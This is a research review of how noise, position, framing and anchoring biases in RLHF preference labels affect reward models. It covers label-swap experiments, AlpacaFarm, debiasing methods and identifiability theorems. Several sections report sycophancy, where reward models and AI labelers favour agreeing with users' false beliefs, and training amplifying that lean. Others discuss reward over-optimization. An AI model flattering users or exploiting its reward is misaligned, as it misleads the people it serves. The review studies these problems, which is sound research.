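Wu tested how much label error a reward model can tolerate, using 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preference labels released by Anthropic. Wu randomly swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of pairs, then trained two small reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 2B (about 2 billion), on each version of the data. The swaps did not come from a measured framing, order or anchoring effect, so their rates don't estimate how many labels such effects change.

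For DeBERTa, the reward signal (the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses) halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped. For Gemma, it halved at about 33%. Accuracy on pairs with their original labels fell much more slowly. The figures for DeBERTa are below.

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the model trained on unswapped labels |
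|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that randomly swapping 23% of labels will halve a score gap of 1.10 but leave the ranking unchanged. If every score is halved, picking the best of several responses gives the same result, and in reinforcement learning a developer can compensate by giving the reward more weight.

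Changes in the ranking are more serious. With 10% swaps, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the pairs differently, but its accuracy fell by 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Many of these pairs were probably close calls, and two models trained on the same clean labels with different random seeds would presumably disagree on some of them too.

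Wu warns that a developer who checks only accuracy would not notice the problem. Statistical tests did detect the 10% swaps, but they required several trained models or a reference model known to be clean. Wu also recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, went unnoticed for months after its release. The corrected ratings favored a different response in nearly half of the examples.

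Random label swaps also seemed to strengthen DeBERTa's preference for longer responses, even though the swaps were unrelated to length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% swaps. With 50% swaps the labels carry no information, but the model still tended to rank longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. The ordinary correlation fell back to 0.15, so the trend depends partly on the measure. A reward model that cannot learn much from its labels may rely on surface features instead, in which case random error would not entirely average out.

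In another test, Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the clearest cases or the closest calls. Swapping the clearest cases left the signal largely intact and changed DeBERTa's ranking on 23% of test pairs, while swapping the closest calls nearly destroyed the signal and changed the ranking on 40%. This is somewhat surprising, because a reversed clear case contradicts the correct scores more strongly than a reversed close call does. Wu suggests that close calls contribute disproportionately to what the reward model learns.

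This result is relevant because position bias is also strongest in close calls. But Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, whereas a labeler who decides close calls by position gets about half of them right when the order is shuffled. Real order effects should therefore do less damage than this test suggests. A framing effect could do damage closer to what the test found if the wording pushed most close calls in the same direction.

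To test how the swapped labels would affect a chatbot's responses, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and let each reward model pick the best. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. The clean model's picks scored 0.335 higher than random ones, but those of the model trained with 50% swaps scored no higher than random ones. Yet every reward model, including that one, gave its own picks higher scores when it had more responses to choose from. The test did not include a full round of reinforcement learning. The scoring model also shares the biases of the original human labels, so any framing effect in them would count as correct.

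### Labels that are too consistent

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to imitate human labels, found that labels can be too consistent. It built a cheap substitute from AI labelers when collecting human labels was the main expense of experimenting with RLHF. Measured by agreement, GPT-4 with a single prompt was already a good substitute. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another human did (66%).

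Dubois and colleagues saw over-optimization when they trained with human labels but not with GPT-4's, a difference that the agreement rate did not show. In over-optimization, the reward model's scores keep rising during training, but at some point people begin to like the responses less, because the reward model only approximates what people want. Someone who had tested only with GPT-4's labels would have concluded that they could safely train for much longer. They would also have picked the wrong method, because with GPT-4's labels, choosing the best of 1,024 responses looked much better than reinforcement learning, while with human labels it looked worse.

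The researchers then replaced the single labeler with 13, made from different models and prompts, and flipped 25% of the labels at random. Over-optimization appeared and was strongest with both changes, though flipping labels alone seemed to be enough to cause it. They measured variability as how often one label differed from the majority of three others.

| Source of labels | Variability |
|---|---|
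| GPT-4 with one prompt | 0.10 |
| 13 AI labelers | 0.26 |
| Human annotators | 0.35 |
| 13 AI labelers with 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 |

The human figure includes both disagreement between people and inconsistency within one person, and the experiment doesn't show how much of either comes from wording or order. The flips were also unrelated to the content of the responses. *AlpacaFarm* therefore shows that human-like noise can reproduce a human-like training problem, but not whether a human-like framing effect would do so.

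It also can't show what a consistent bias does, because people judged the models trained on human labels and GPT-4 judged the models trained on GPT-4 labels. If GPT-4 consistently overvalued some style, a model that learned to exploit this would have kept winning, so the lack of a decline is weak evidence that training on GPT-4's labels was safe.

In a smaller comparison, people judged all the models, which avoided this problem. They compared each model's responses with those of DaVinci-003, as Bansal and colleagues did.

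| Training | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|
| Human labels | 55% |
| GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| None beyond learning to follow instructions | 44% |
| 13 AI labelers with flipped labels | 43% |

The labels that best imitated human variability produced no improvement, although they were somewhat noisier than human labels. Dubois and colleagues conclude that the right amount of variability depends on the purpose, because consistent labels were better for training a model to use, while variable labels better predicted how a method would behave with human annotators. The model trained on GPT-4's labels still scored five points below the one trained on human labels, even though GPT-4's labels were more consistent. Some of that gap could reflect shared taste, since the human judges may have preferred the model trained on labels from people like themselves.

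### How training amplifies a small lean

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a bias in the labels grows during training. Their example is sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed, but the argument covers any property a response can have. In an idealized version of reinforcement learning, training changes the probability of each response y according to its score:

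π_trained(y) = π_base(y) × e^(β r(y)) / Z

π_base is the model before this training, and β sets how strongly training pursues the reward. Z is the average of e^(β r) over the base model's responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let g(y) be 1 if a response has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The property's share of responses then changes by

E_trained[g] − E_base[g] = Cov_base(g, e^(β r)) / Z

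where E is an average and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when responses with the property tend to have higher values of e^(β r). When β is small, the property becomes more common if

E_base[r | g = 1] > E_base[r | g = 0]

In other words, responses with the property must have a higher average score than those without it.

Training can turn a slight preference in the labels into a strong one in the model. Suppose labelers choose agreement over correction 55% of the time, and all agreeing responses get one score and all correcting responses another. The difference between the scores is ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. If the base model agrees half the time and β is 10, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(10 × 0.20) ≈ 7.4, so the trained model agrees 88% of the time. Training also amplifies harmless preferences. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives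 an example in which people may use either of two synonyms, but the trained model picks one nearly every time.

The shift also depends on how often the base model agrees with false claims. If it almost never does, training has few such responses to reinforce.

Shapira and colleagues connect the reward gap to the labels by taking pairs of agreeing and correcting responses and averaging the log-odds that labelers choose the agreeing one. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the labels, agreeing responses get a higher average reward exactly when this average is positive. It can be negative even when labelers choose agreement in most comparisons. If they choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, agreement wins 54% of comparisons. But the average log-odds is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10 ≈ −0.09, so the average reward is slightly higher for correcting responses.

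A researcher can apply this to a framing effect by measuring how much a change of wording shifts the log-odds that labelers prefer a certain kind of response. If asking which response is "less harmful" raises the odds of choosing the more cautious one in every pair, training will make caution more common than if labelers had been asked which is "more helpful." A wording that only makes labelers less certain would move the log-odds toward zero without favoring cautious responses.

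For each prompt containing a false belief, Shapira and colleagues sampled 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring response from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. The researchers measured the bias toward agreement in the reward models but did not trace it to particular labels.

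### From training labels to reward models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined both training labels and the reward models trained on them. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response used a list or similar structure, the labels favored it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they favored it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time and compared four reward models' choices with people's choices. Across five features, the exaggeration had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

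The individual features only partly support reading this as amplification. The reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on jargon, where the labels leaned only slightly. They disagreed only about 15% of the time on structure, where the labels leaned most, because people liked the structured versions too. The size of the lean therefore doesn't predict how far a reward model will depart from people. Exaggerated jargon may also put people off when the ordinary jargon in the training data does not.

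Adding training pairs in which the exaggerated response always lost reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had not favored either feature more than people did, so the correction made them favor both too little.

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human annotators with written rules or supervision by models. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as labelers, the models chose the sycophantic response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Training on these models' labels would start from a much stronger bias toward sycophancy than training on human labels.

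### Human, AI and mixed labels compared

If AI labels carry their own biases, models trained on them should differ from models trained on human labels, but the difference can be hard to see in overall quality. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), Lee and colleagues found that people had no significant preference between the two kinds of model on summaries or helpful dialogue, and rated the one trained on AI labels as more harmless. The tie is good evidence about average quality, because human judges don't share the AI labelers' position bias and we would expect any preference they had to favor the model trained on human labels. The two models could still have picked up different biases, since differences in opposite directions could cancel out. Judges would also rate a model more highly for any bias they share with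 the human annotators.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, added a known bias to AI labels. They trained some models on clean labels and others on a mixture of 20% clean and 80% biased labels. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The clean labels stood in for human ones but came from a sentiment model for movie reviews and from Claude Haiku 5.5 for summaries and dialogue. The table shows win rates against a fixed set of comparison texts.

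| Task and planted bias | Judge | Before training | Mixed labels | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews, favoring the first response in close cases | The sentiment model | 50.0% | 83.1% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, favoring longer ones | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.9% | 71.8% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, favoring longer ones | GPT-6 Luna | 48.8% | 71.9% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, favoring text the labeler finds likely | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.1% | 57.0% | 64.5% |
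| Dialogue, favoring text the labeler finds likely | GPT-6 Luna | 52.5% | 53.8% | 58.9% |

As scored by the judge that supplied the clean labels, the mixed labels kept 83% of the possible gain with position bias, 69% with length bias and 44% with the bias towards likely text. This order fits the distinction between random and systematic error, because a response's position was unrelated to its quality. But the tasks differ too much for this to be strong evidence.

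The results also depended on the judge. For summaries, switching from mixed to clean labels gained 9.8 points when judged by Haiku, which had supplied the clean labels, but 5.2 when judged by GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in the training. A model trained on Haiku's labels probably learns some of Haiku's own preferences. With Haiku as the only judge, one method that Xia and colleagues propose for correcting biased labels would have looked like a clear success. It raised the win rate on summaries from 65.6% to 69.8% when Haiku judged, but the rate fell from 67.7% to 67.0% when GPT-6 Luna did.

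These corrections estimate the AI labeler's error on pairs that also have a human label, then adjust for it across the whole dataset. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, use the idea for image generators, where their AI labeler favored consistent style and people favored photographic realism. On pairs with a human label, training aims at this target:

AI label + (number of all pairs / number of human-labeled pairs) × (human label − AI label)

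For pairs that only the AI labeled, the training target is the AI label. If people have labeled a quarter of the pairs, the multiplier on the difference between the human and AI labels is 4. Suppose the AI labeler gives image A a 30% chance of being better, and a person chooses A. The target for that pair is 0.3 + 4 × (1 − 0.3) = 3.1. Averaged with three similar pairs that only the AI labeled, the target is (3.1 + 3 × 0.3)/4 = 1, the same as if people had chosen A in all four. Pham and colleagues report results close to those from training entirely on human labels, using a quarter as many human labels.

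The correction treats the human labels as the truth. If the wording of the question influenced the people who supplied them, the correction would replace the AI labeler's response to the wording with the human one. To remove the human effect as well, a developer would first have to collect human labels under several wordings.

Training without human labels can go wrong in a different way. In *SAIL* (2026), an image generator learns from preference pairs that it produces itself. Without any human preference data, its performance dropped sharply in the second round. *SAIL* attributes the drop partly to overfitting and partly to the model's growing inability to tell good images from bad. The scores came from automatic measures, including HPSv2, which was trained on human preference labels and may favor models trained on similar labels.

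In Bansal and colleagues' study, the advantage of one kind of training label depended on whether human judges rated responses or chose between them, so even human judges don't provide a neutral measure. None of these comparisons used models trained on labels collected under different wordings or anchors. To find out whether a framing effect in the labels reaches the chatbot, researchers would need to train two models on the same pairs, each labeled under a different wording, and use judges who see both wordings equally often.

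## Whether a bias can be separated from a preference

Before developers can remove a bias from preference labels, they have to separate it from the preference. For position bias, comparing the labels for both orders of a pair usually provides enough information to estimate the bias. Framing effects are harder to separate because, if a new wording changes which response people choose, the labels show that the wording mattered, but someone still has to decide which choice counts as the mistake.

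### Solving for position bias

Suppose response A's true reward is 0.4 higher than response B's, and a labeler gives whichever response comes first a bonus of 1.0. A's chances of winning are then

sigmoid(0.4 + 1.0) ≈ 80% when A comes first

sigmoid(0.4 − 1.0) ≈ 35% when A comes second

The average is 58%, close to the 60% that a labeler without the bonus would produce. A developer who always showed A second would conclude that B was better.

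As in the earlier example with a larger bonus, averaging the percentages understates the gap. The developer can recover the gap exactly by first converting each percentage to log-odds, which gives 1.4 and −0.6. Half their sum is the true gap, 0.4, and half their difference is the bonus, 1.0.

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that when two responses are nearly equal in quality, averaging the percentages multiplies the gap between them by about 1 − D², where D is how often the labeler picks the first of two equally good responses minus how often it picks the second. A bonus of 1.0 gives D = 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, so the gap of 0.4 shrinks to about 0.31. In tests on 15 AI labelers, the observed shrinkage closely matched the formula.

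The loss was small for most of those labelers. With both orders averaged, the typical labeler seemed 93% as sensitive to quality as it did in a statistical model with a term for position, but Llama 4 Scout seemed only 54% as sensitive. A developer who discards labelers that seem insensitive could therefore discard some that can tell good responses from bad but have a strong position bias. But one labeler picked the first response in over 99% of judgments, and its sensitivity to quality was undetectable even with the position term.

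A developer may be able to separate position bias from quality without swapping every pair. According to *DIAL*, this is possible as long as no set of quality scores could produce the same pattern as the bias. Suppose A scores 0.4 above B, B scores 0.4 above C, and a labeler adds a bonus of 1.0 to the log-odds of whichever response it sees first. If it sees A before B, B before C and A before C, the log-odds for the first response are 1.4, 1.4 and 1.8. Without a bonus, the first two would add up to the third. Instead they add up to 2.8, which is 1.0 more than the third, so the bonus must be 1.0. A single pair shown in one order would not be enough to separate the bonus from the difference in quality.

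All of this assumes the bonus is the same for every pair. In *BayesJudge*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the first position in both orders for 38 pairs of summaries and the second position in both orders for 68. The fitted bias was close to zero, but opposite leanings on different pairs may have cancelled out. Random answers to close calls could also produce a similar mixture.

The limits of the response scale can also distort these estimates. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses the same half-sum and half-difference for verdicts from −2 ("B much better") to +2 ("A much better"), and warns of distortion near the ends. If A's true advantage is 2 and the first position adds 1, the verdict should be +3 when A comes first and +1 when A comes second, but the scale stops at +2. The calculation then underestimates both A's advantage (1.5 instead of 2) and the position bonus (0.5 instead of 1).

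### When the wording reverses the choice

Now suppose A and B are messages to a patient who is frightened by a test result. A scores two points higher for accuracy, and B scores two points higher for warmth. When the question is "Which is the better answer?", labelers give accuracy a weight of 1.0 and warmth a weight of 0.2. When it is "Which is the better reply?", they give accuracy 0.4 and warmth 1.0. A's advantage is 1.0 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.6 with the first wording and 0.4 × 2 − 1.0 × 2 = −1.2 with the second. The bonus for coming first is still 1.0.

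| Wording | A chosen when first | A chosen when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which is the better answer?" | 93% | 65% | 79% |
| "Which is the better reply?" | 45% | 10% | 27% |

A wins in both orders with one wording and loses in both with the other, so swapping the order leaves the disagreement in place.

The developer could also average over the wordings, which gives A 53%. But if they add "Which is the better message?" and it has the same effect as "reply," A's share falls to 45% and B wins. Averaging over order cancels a constant position bonus because a pair of responses has exactly two orders, so the bonus helps each response equally. There is no complete list of wordings, though, and their effects may not cancel. Averaging the first two wordings is equivalent to giving accuracy a weight of 0.7 and warmth a weight of 0.6. A developer may have good reasons for those weights,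 for example if patients use both words equally often, but choosing them means deciding what the labels should represent.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves a closely related limit for labelers that favor a fixed feature of a response, such as elaboration. Suppose a terse response has a quality of 1.0 and an elaborate one has a quality of 0.5, but the labeler adds 1.0 for elaboration, so it compares 1.0 with 1.5. The labels would be the same if the elaborate response really had a quality of 1.5 and the labeler added nothing. In general, a developer can raise the assumed quality of every elaborate response by any amount, lower the assumed bonus by the same amount, and predict the same labels. More data doesn't help. In 48 sets of real AI verdicts, the comparisons contained no information about how to divide the score between quality and bonus, even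 in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. Position bias doesn't have this problem because the same response can appear in either position.

The same algebra applies to the example of the frightened patient. In labels collected with both wordings, A leads B by 1.6 points when the wording is "answer" and trails by 1.2 when it is "reply", a shift of 2.8 points. The labels are equally consistent with A truly leading by 1.6 and "reply" distorting the judgment, or with B truly leading by 1.2 and "answer" distorting it.

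Xu and colleagues describe two ways to separate a bias from a preference, and both use information from outside the original labels. The first is to have the labeler compare a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. If the two versions are equally good, any preference for the elaborate one is bias, but someone has to judge that they are equally good. That judgment was reasonable in the experiments because the elaboration added no content. The second is to use a few trusted labels to check whether a correction helps. Correcting for length without this check can do harm. On a set of summaries where human scores rose with length, it reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

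### What behavior leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much broader limit. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behavior, because a planner can produce the same behavior whatever the reward is.

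Imagine an annotator who picks the accurate message when asked for the better answer and the warm one when asked for the better reply. Several accounts fit:

- The annotator wants accuracy, and the word "reply" distracts them.
- They want warmth, and the word "answer" distracts them.
- They want nothing in particular and follow a habit.
- They want the message they reject each time, and always choose against their own wishes.

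These accounts predict the same labels. Collecting more labels wouldn't help tell them apart, because the theorem already assumes an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Any explanation has a reversed version, in which the person wants the opposite and always fails to get it, that needs only a couple of extra minus signs. The account based on habit is also short, since it needs little more than a description of the behavior.

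Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable explanation has to specify how far each choice departs from what the person wants, including oddities such as why irrelevant numbers seem to shift what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. They conjecture, but do not prove, that this makes it longer than the degenerate explanations. A good objection is that a person's real wants and biases may be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate that person's behavior, in which case a search for the simplest explanation could find them. The objection is much weaker against the reversed explanation, which is about as short as the explanation it reverses.

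We can rule out the reversed explanation by assuming that people choose what they want more often than not. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about wants or rationality that we can't get from observation alone. RLHF already relies on it, and few people would object. But it doesn't settle whether the annotator wants accuracy or warmth, because they choose each half the time.

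People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Most would probably agree that a number from a wheel of fortune should not affect the score of an essay. They have much less basis for judgment in the case of "answer" and "reply." Asking the annotator which choice they stand by may help, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that question order also affects how people assess their own values.

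An outside standard sometimes makes it possible to separate a bias from a preference. Dandekar and colleagues found that videos of crashes made people favor cautious driving. They define the ideal belief about the car as the one that leads labelers to produce labels that train the best-performing car. This definition requires a true measure of good driving, which the theory assumes, but developers have no such measure for how warm a chatbot should be.

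The theorem applies to an AI labeler's behavior as well as to a person's. But developers usually need to know whether the AI's labels match what people want, not what the AI itself wants. If they check this against human labels, they still have to interpret the human behavior.

### Biases that reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) show in *Human irrationality* that biased behavior sometimes reveals more about what a person wants than rational behavior does, if the observer models the bias correctly.

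Random error is the simplest example. A labeler who always picks the better response chooses A whether it is better by 0.1 or by 5. A labeler whose errors follow the sigmoid chooses A 52% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second, so we can infer from the percentages how much better A is. Chan and colleagues prove that in some situations the probabilities of noisy choices identify a person's reward function completely, while perfectly rational choices reveal nothing about it.

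A known position bias can similarly help show how far apart two responses are. If a labeler makes no random errors but adds 1.0 to the score of whichever response comes first, response A must be more than 1.0 better than B to win in both orders. If the first response wins both times, the two are within 1.0 of each other. Without the bias, the labels would show only which response was better.

Chan and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people whose preferences they knew. They built in eight kinds of irrationality, including random error, short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion, and had an observer infer the reward function from the behavior. Every kind except loss aversion improved the inference at some strength. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all of them, so the observer learned almost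 nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them and would otherwise merge, so the observer learned about half of what there was to know about the reward function.

An observer who wrongly assumed that a systematically biased person made only random errors, however, could do worse than one who ignored the behavior and kept the initial guess. In one example, a person heads for a nearby reward because they do not look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The observer concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as valuable as the larger one. The Bradley-Terry formula also treats annotators' errors as random.

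This is a warning about the standard method, but it doesn't show how much the assumption damages preference labels, because the simulated people planned sequences of actions and none showed framing or order effects. Assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength often worked better than assuming random error, so a rough estimate of position bias may be better than none.

It can be difficult to work out how a bias changes scores, as the anchoring example from the first section shows. Annotators gave a response an average of 6 after seeing a colleague's score of 3, and 7.5 after seeing a 9. At least two explanations fit these averages. If annotators move a quarter of the way from the score they would have given on their own towards the anchor, their own score averages 7. If the low anchor pulls them down and the high one has no effect, it averages 7.5. A group that saw no earlier score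 would help to decide between the two.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that researchers can get a better model of behavior by building in findings from psychology or by learning the model from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behavior alone is not enough data to learn such a model. Researchers would also need cases where they know what people wanted, as in the delivery game whose scoring rules Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught their participants.

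### Speaking for people who follow the wording

Economists have a way to draw limited conclusions without a full model of the bias. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, start from people who would choose the same option however the question is framed. Suppose 80% of annotators choose response X under one wording and 50% choose it under another, and each annotator sees only one wording. Goldin and Reck's method relies on four assumptions:

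- The wording does not change what people want.
- Chance decides who sees which wording.
- Anyone who would choose the same response under both wordings prefers it.
- The first wording never pushes anyone away from X.

The 50% who choose X under the less favorable wording would then choose it under either wording, and the 20% who reject X under the favorable wording would reject it under either. The remaining 30% would choose whichever option the wording favors. Among the consistent 70%, 50/70 ≈ 71% prefer X, although nobody can tell from a single answer which annotators are consistent.

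For the whole group, the share who prefer X is between 50% and 80%, depending on the true preferences of the 30% who switch between wordings. Without the fourth assumption, the range is much wider. For example, 30% might always choose X, 50% might choose it only under the first wording and 20% only under the second. Then 80% would still choose X under the first wording and 50% under the second, but only 30% of annotators would be consistent. The share who prefer X could then be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

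Mixing the two wordings equally gives X 65%. Goldin and Reck note that this pulls the result towards an even split, because people who follow the wording divide equally between the options. A reward model would learn a reward gap of 0.62 from the mixture and 0.92 from the consistent annotators. Developers who remove inconsistent annotators, as Ghafouri and colleagues did in their analysis, would get the larger gap. That gap represents everyone only if the people who follow the wording have the same preferences as those who don't.

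Goldin and Reck use data on workplace pensions to show how much estimates of people's preferences depend on assumptions about those who follow the default. When employees had to sign up, 49% joined, and when the company enrolled them unless they opted out, 86% did. By the same reasoning, 63% of employees would make the same choice under either default (49% joining and 14% staying out), and 78% of them preferred to join. The data fit two different assumptions about the other 37%. If employees with the same pay, age, sex and race have the same preferences whether or not they follow the default, about 71% of this group preferred to join. If people follow the default because they care little about the choice, the estimate is 56%.

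Another approach is to change how easily the wording sways people. Suppose that with more time per pair, 75% of annotators choose X under the first wording and 55% under the second. The share of annotators who answer consistently has then grown from 70% to 80%, and the share who consistently choose X has grown from 50% to 55%, so half of the newly consistent annotators prefer X. This doesn't show what the 20% who still follow the wording prefer. It also requires that extra time affects only how well people express a preference. If annotators construct their preferences while answering, more time may lead them to a different preference, which would be mistaken for their original one. The first assumption has a similar weakness, since it requires people to have a preference that is independent of the wording. Someone who thinks the 30% who originally followed the wording have no real preference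 could reasonably report only that 71% of the consistent annotators chose X.

A developer can give the same AI labeler both wordings in separate prompts and see which verdicts change, which makes the fourth assumption unnecessary. But the percentages then describe pairs of responses instead of people. The pairs whose verdicts change are probably the close calls, so the pairs with stable verdicts are a poor guide to them.

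A developer does need the fourth assumption when pooling several AI labelers that each see a pair in only one order, but it is unlikely to hold. Xu and colleagues estimated position effects ranging from −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat to +1.74 for DeepSeek-Coder, so coming first helps a response with some labelers and hurts it with others. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that the direction also varies when labelers choose from a list of scores. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first score listed too often, while Gemma 3 27B picked the last one too often.

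The third assumption is doubtful for AI labelers too, because a labeler can be consistently wrong. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of responses with equal content, it preferred the more elaborate one every time. Keeping only the verdicts that stay the same when the order of the responses is swapped would not remove that preference.

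## Whether AI labels are better targets without the effects

An AI labeler that gave the same verdict regardless of order, wording or anchor would be more consistent than the people it replaces. Whether developers should prefer its labels depends on whether they want labels to match the answers people give, the judgments people would keep after reflection, or a stated standard of quality.

### Three things a label can be faithful to

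In a hypothetical example, a user asks a chatbot whether to quit a steady job and write a novel. Response A asks about savings and mentions that most first novels earn little. Response B warmly urges the user to go for it. When a developer asks annotators which response is more helpful, 60% choose B. After the same annotators have had a day to think, seen the question in several wordings and had a chance to change their answers, 70% choose A. Under the developer's written guidelines, however, the assistant should not push users either way on a major life decision. Both responses do, so by that standard they are equally bad.

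| What the label matches | Share for A | Reward gap in A's favor |
|---|---|---|
| The answers annotators give | 40% | −0.41 |
| The judgments they keep after reflection | 70% | 0.85 |
| The written guidelines | 50% (a tie) | 0 |

A reward model would rank B first in the first case, A first in the second and neither in the third. An AI labeler that gave A 70% would look unreliable if researchers compared it with the original labels, but excellent if they let the annotators reconsider first.

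Researchers usually compare AI labelers with the answers people gave. JudgeBench tests them against a standard of correctness. Comparing them with what annotators would prefer on reflection is hardest, because researchers have to go back to the annotators, and the wording of the new questions could influence their answers too.

### The argument for removing the effects

The argument for removing framing, order and anchoring effects is that they depend on features people themselves regard as irrelevant, and a training target should not depend on such features. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly think a model should not learn variation that follows surface wording or presentation order, though they would often keep variation that comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently in different contexts.

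People do disown some of these influences. The shoppers who compared identical stockings denied that position had affected them, and hardly anyone would defend an estimate because a wheel of fortune suggested it. For less obvious cases, *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008), an economics paper on how a planner could choose for someone whose own choices conflict, offers a test. The test is whether a feature belongs to the experience of an option or to the act of choosing it. A car is red whoever picks it, so color belongs to the experience. Bernheim and Rangel call features of the act of choosing "ancillary conditions," such as the way someone presents the alternatives or exposure to an anchor.

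A chatbot's user reads the response but never sees the annotator's question, the rejected response or a colleague's earlier score. By this test, those three belong to the act of choosing, while the wording of a response belongs to the option itself. "90 out of 100 patients survive" and "10 out of 100 patients die" contain the same information, but a frightened patient who reads the first may sleep better. An annotator therefore has a good reason to prefer it, and a labeler that treated the two sentences as equal would miss something users care about. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) makes the same point about a restaurant's decor, which belongs in the description of the option if it changes how people experience the meal.

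The circumstances of a choice can also carry information. Annotators who are asked which response is "less harmful" learn what the developer wants to know. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their labels for the same items when they believed the labels would shape a learning system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it norms they considered desirable. Most people would agree that the purpose of a label is relevant to which label to give.

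Order effects can also come from real comparison. Suppose response A gives the correct maximum dose of a painkiller and response B gives twice as much. Someone who reads A first may notice the error in B, while someone who reads B first may accept its figure and then suspect A of being too cautious. They disagree partly because one was better placed to compare the responses. Averaging over both orders gives their labels equal weight, whereas having annotators reread both responses might remove the disagreement. It is unclear how many human order effects arise this way.

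The first premise is therefore most likely to hold for arbitrary numbers, fairly likely for position and doubtful for many wording effects. Ghafouri and colleagues' distinction is also less clear for wording, because changing a word often affects preferences by drawing attention to a legitimate consideration. Annotators who favor warmth after reading "reply" instead of "answer" are responding to an arbitrary trigger, but warmth is still a good reason to prefer a message.

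The second premise is plausible for an assistant and false for a survey simulation, which has to reproduce people's answers, mistakes included.

Even if we grant both premises, they don't determine what should replace the affected answers. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) illustrates this with an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug first and then said at what prices they would sell it valued it at a median of $7.12. Both groups could leave with the same things. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

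### Whose answers replace the human ones

One argument for keeping the effects is that developers collect preference labels to find out what people want. If annotators choose response A 40% of the time under one wording and 60% under another, an AI labeler that removes this framing effect has to replace their answers with one of its own.

| | First wording | Second wording | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
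| Annotators | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| AI labeler 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| AI labeler 2 | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| AI labeler 3 | 5% | 5% | 0 |

All three AI labelers are free of the framing effect, yet labelers 2 and 3 would train models in opposite directions, and neither is close to what people answered under either wording. A consistency test can't show which one to use. AI labels can also differ from people's in practice, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found when models used as labelers chose sycophantic responses far more often than people did. Ghafouri and colleagues describe alignment as partly a political question about whose judgments count as human values and how those judgments are produced. A developer who replaces people's answers with a model's is deciding whose judgments count, perhaps without noticing.

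The obvious reply is that reproducing annotators' errors does not respect them. If an annotator who cares about accuracy picks a response with a false date because it came first, they would presumably want the label corrected. Labels that copy position bias also don't reflect anyone's view of the responses, and when developers shuffle the order, the bias only adds noise.

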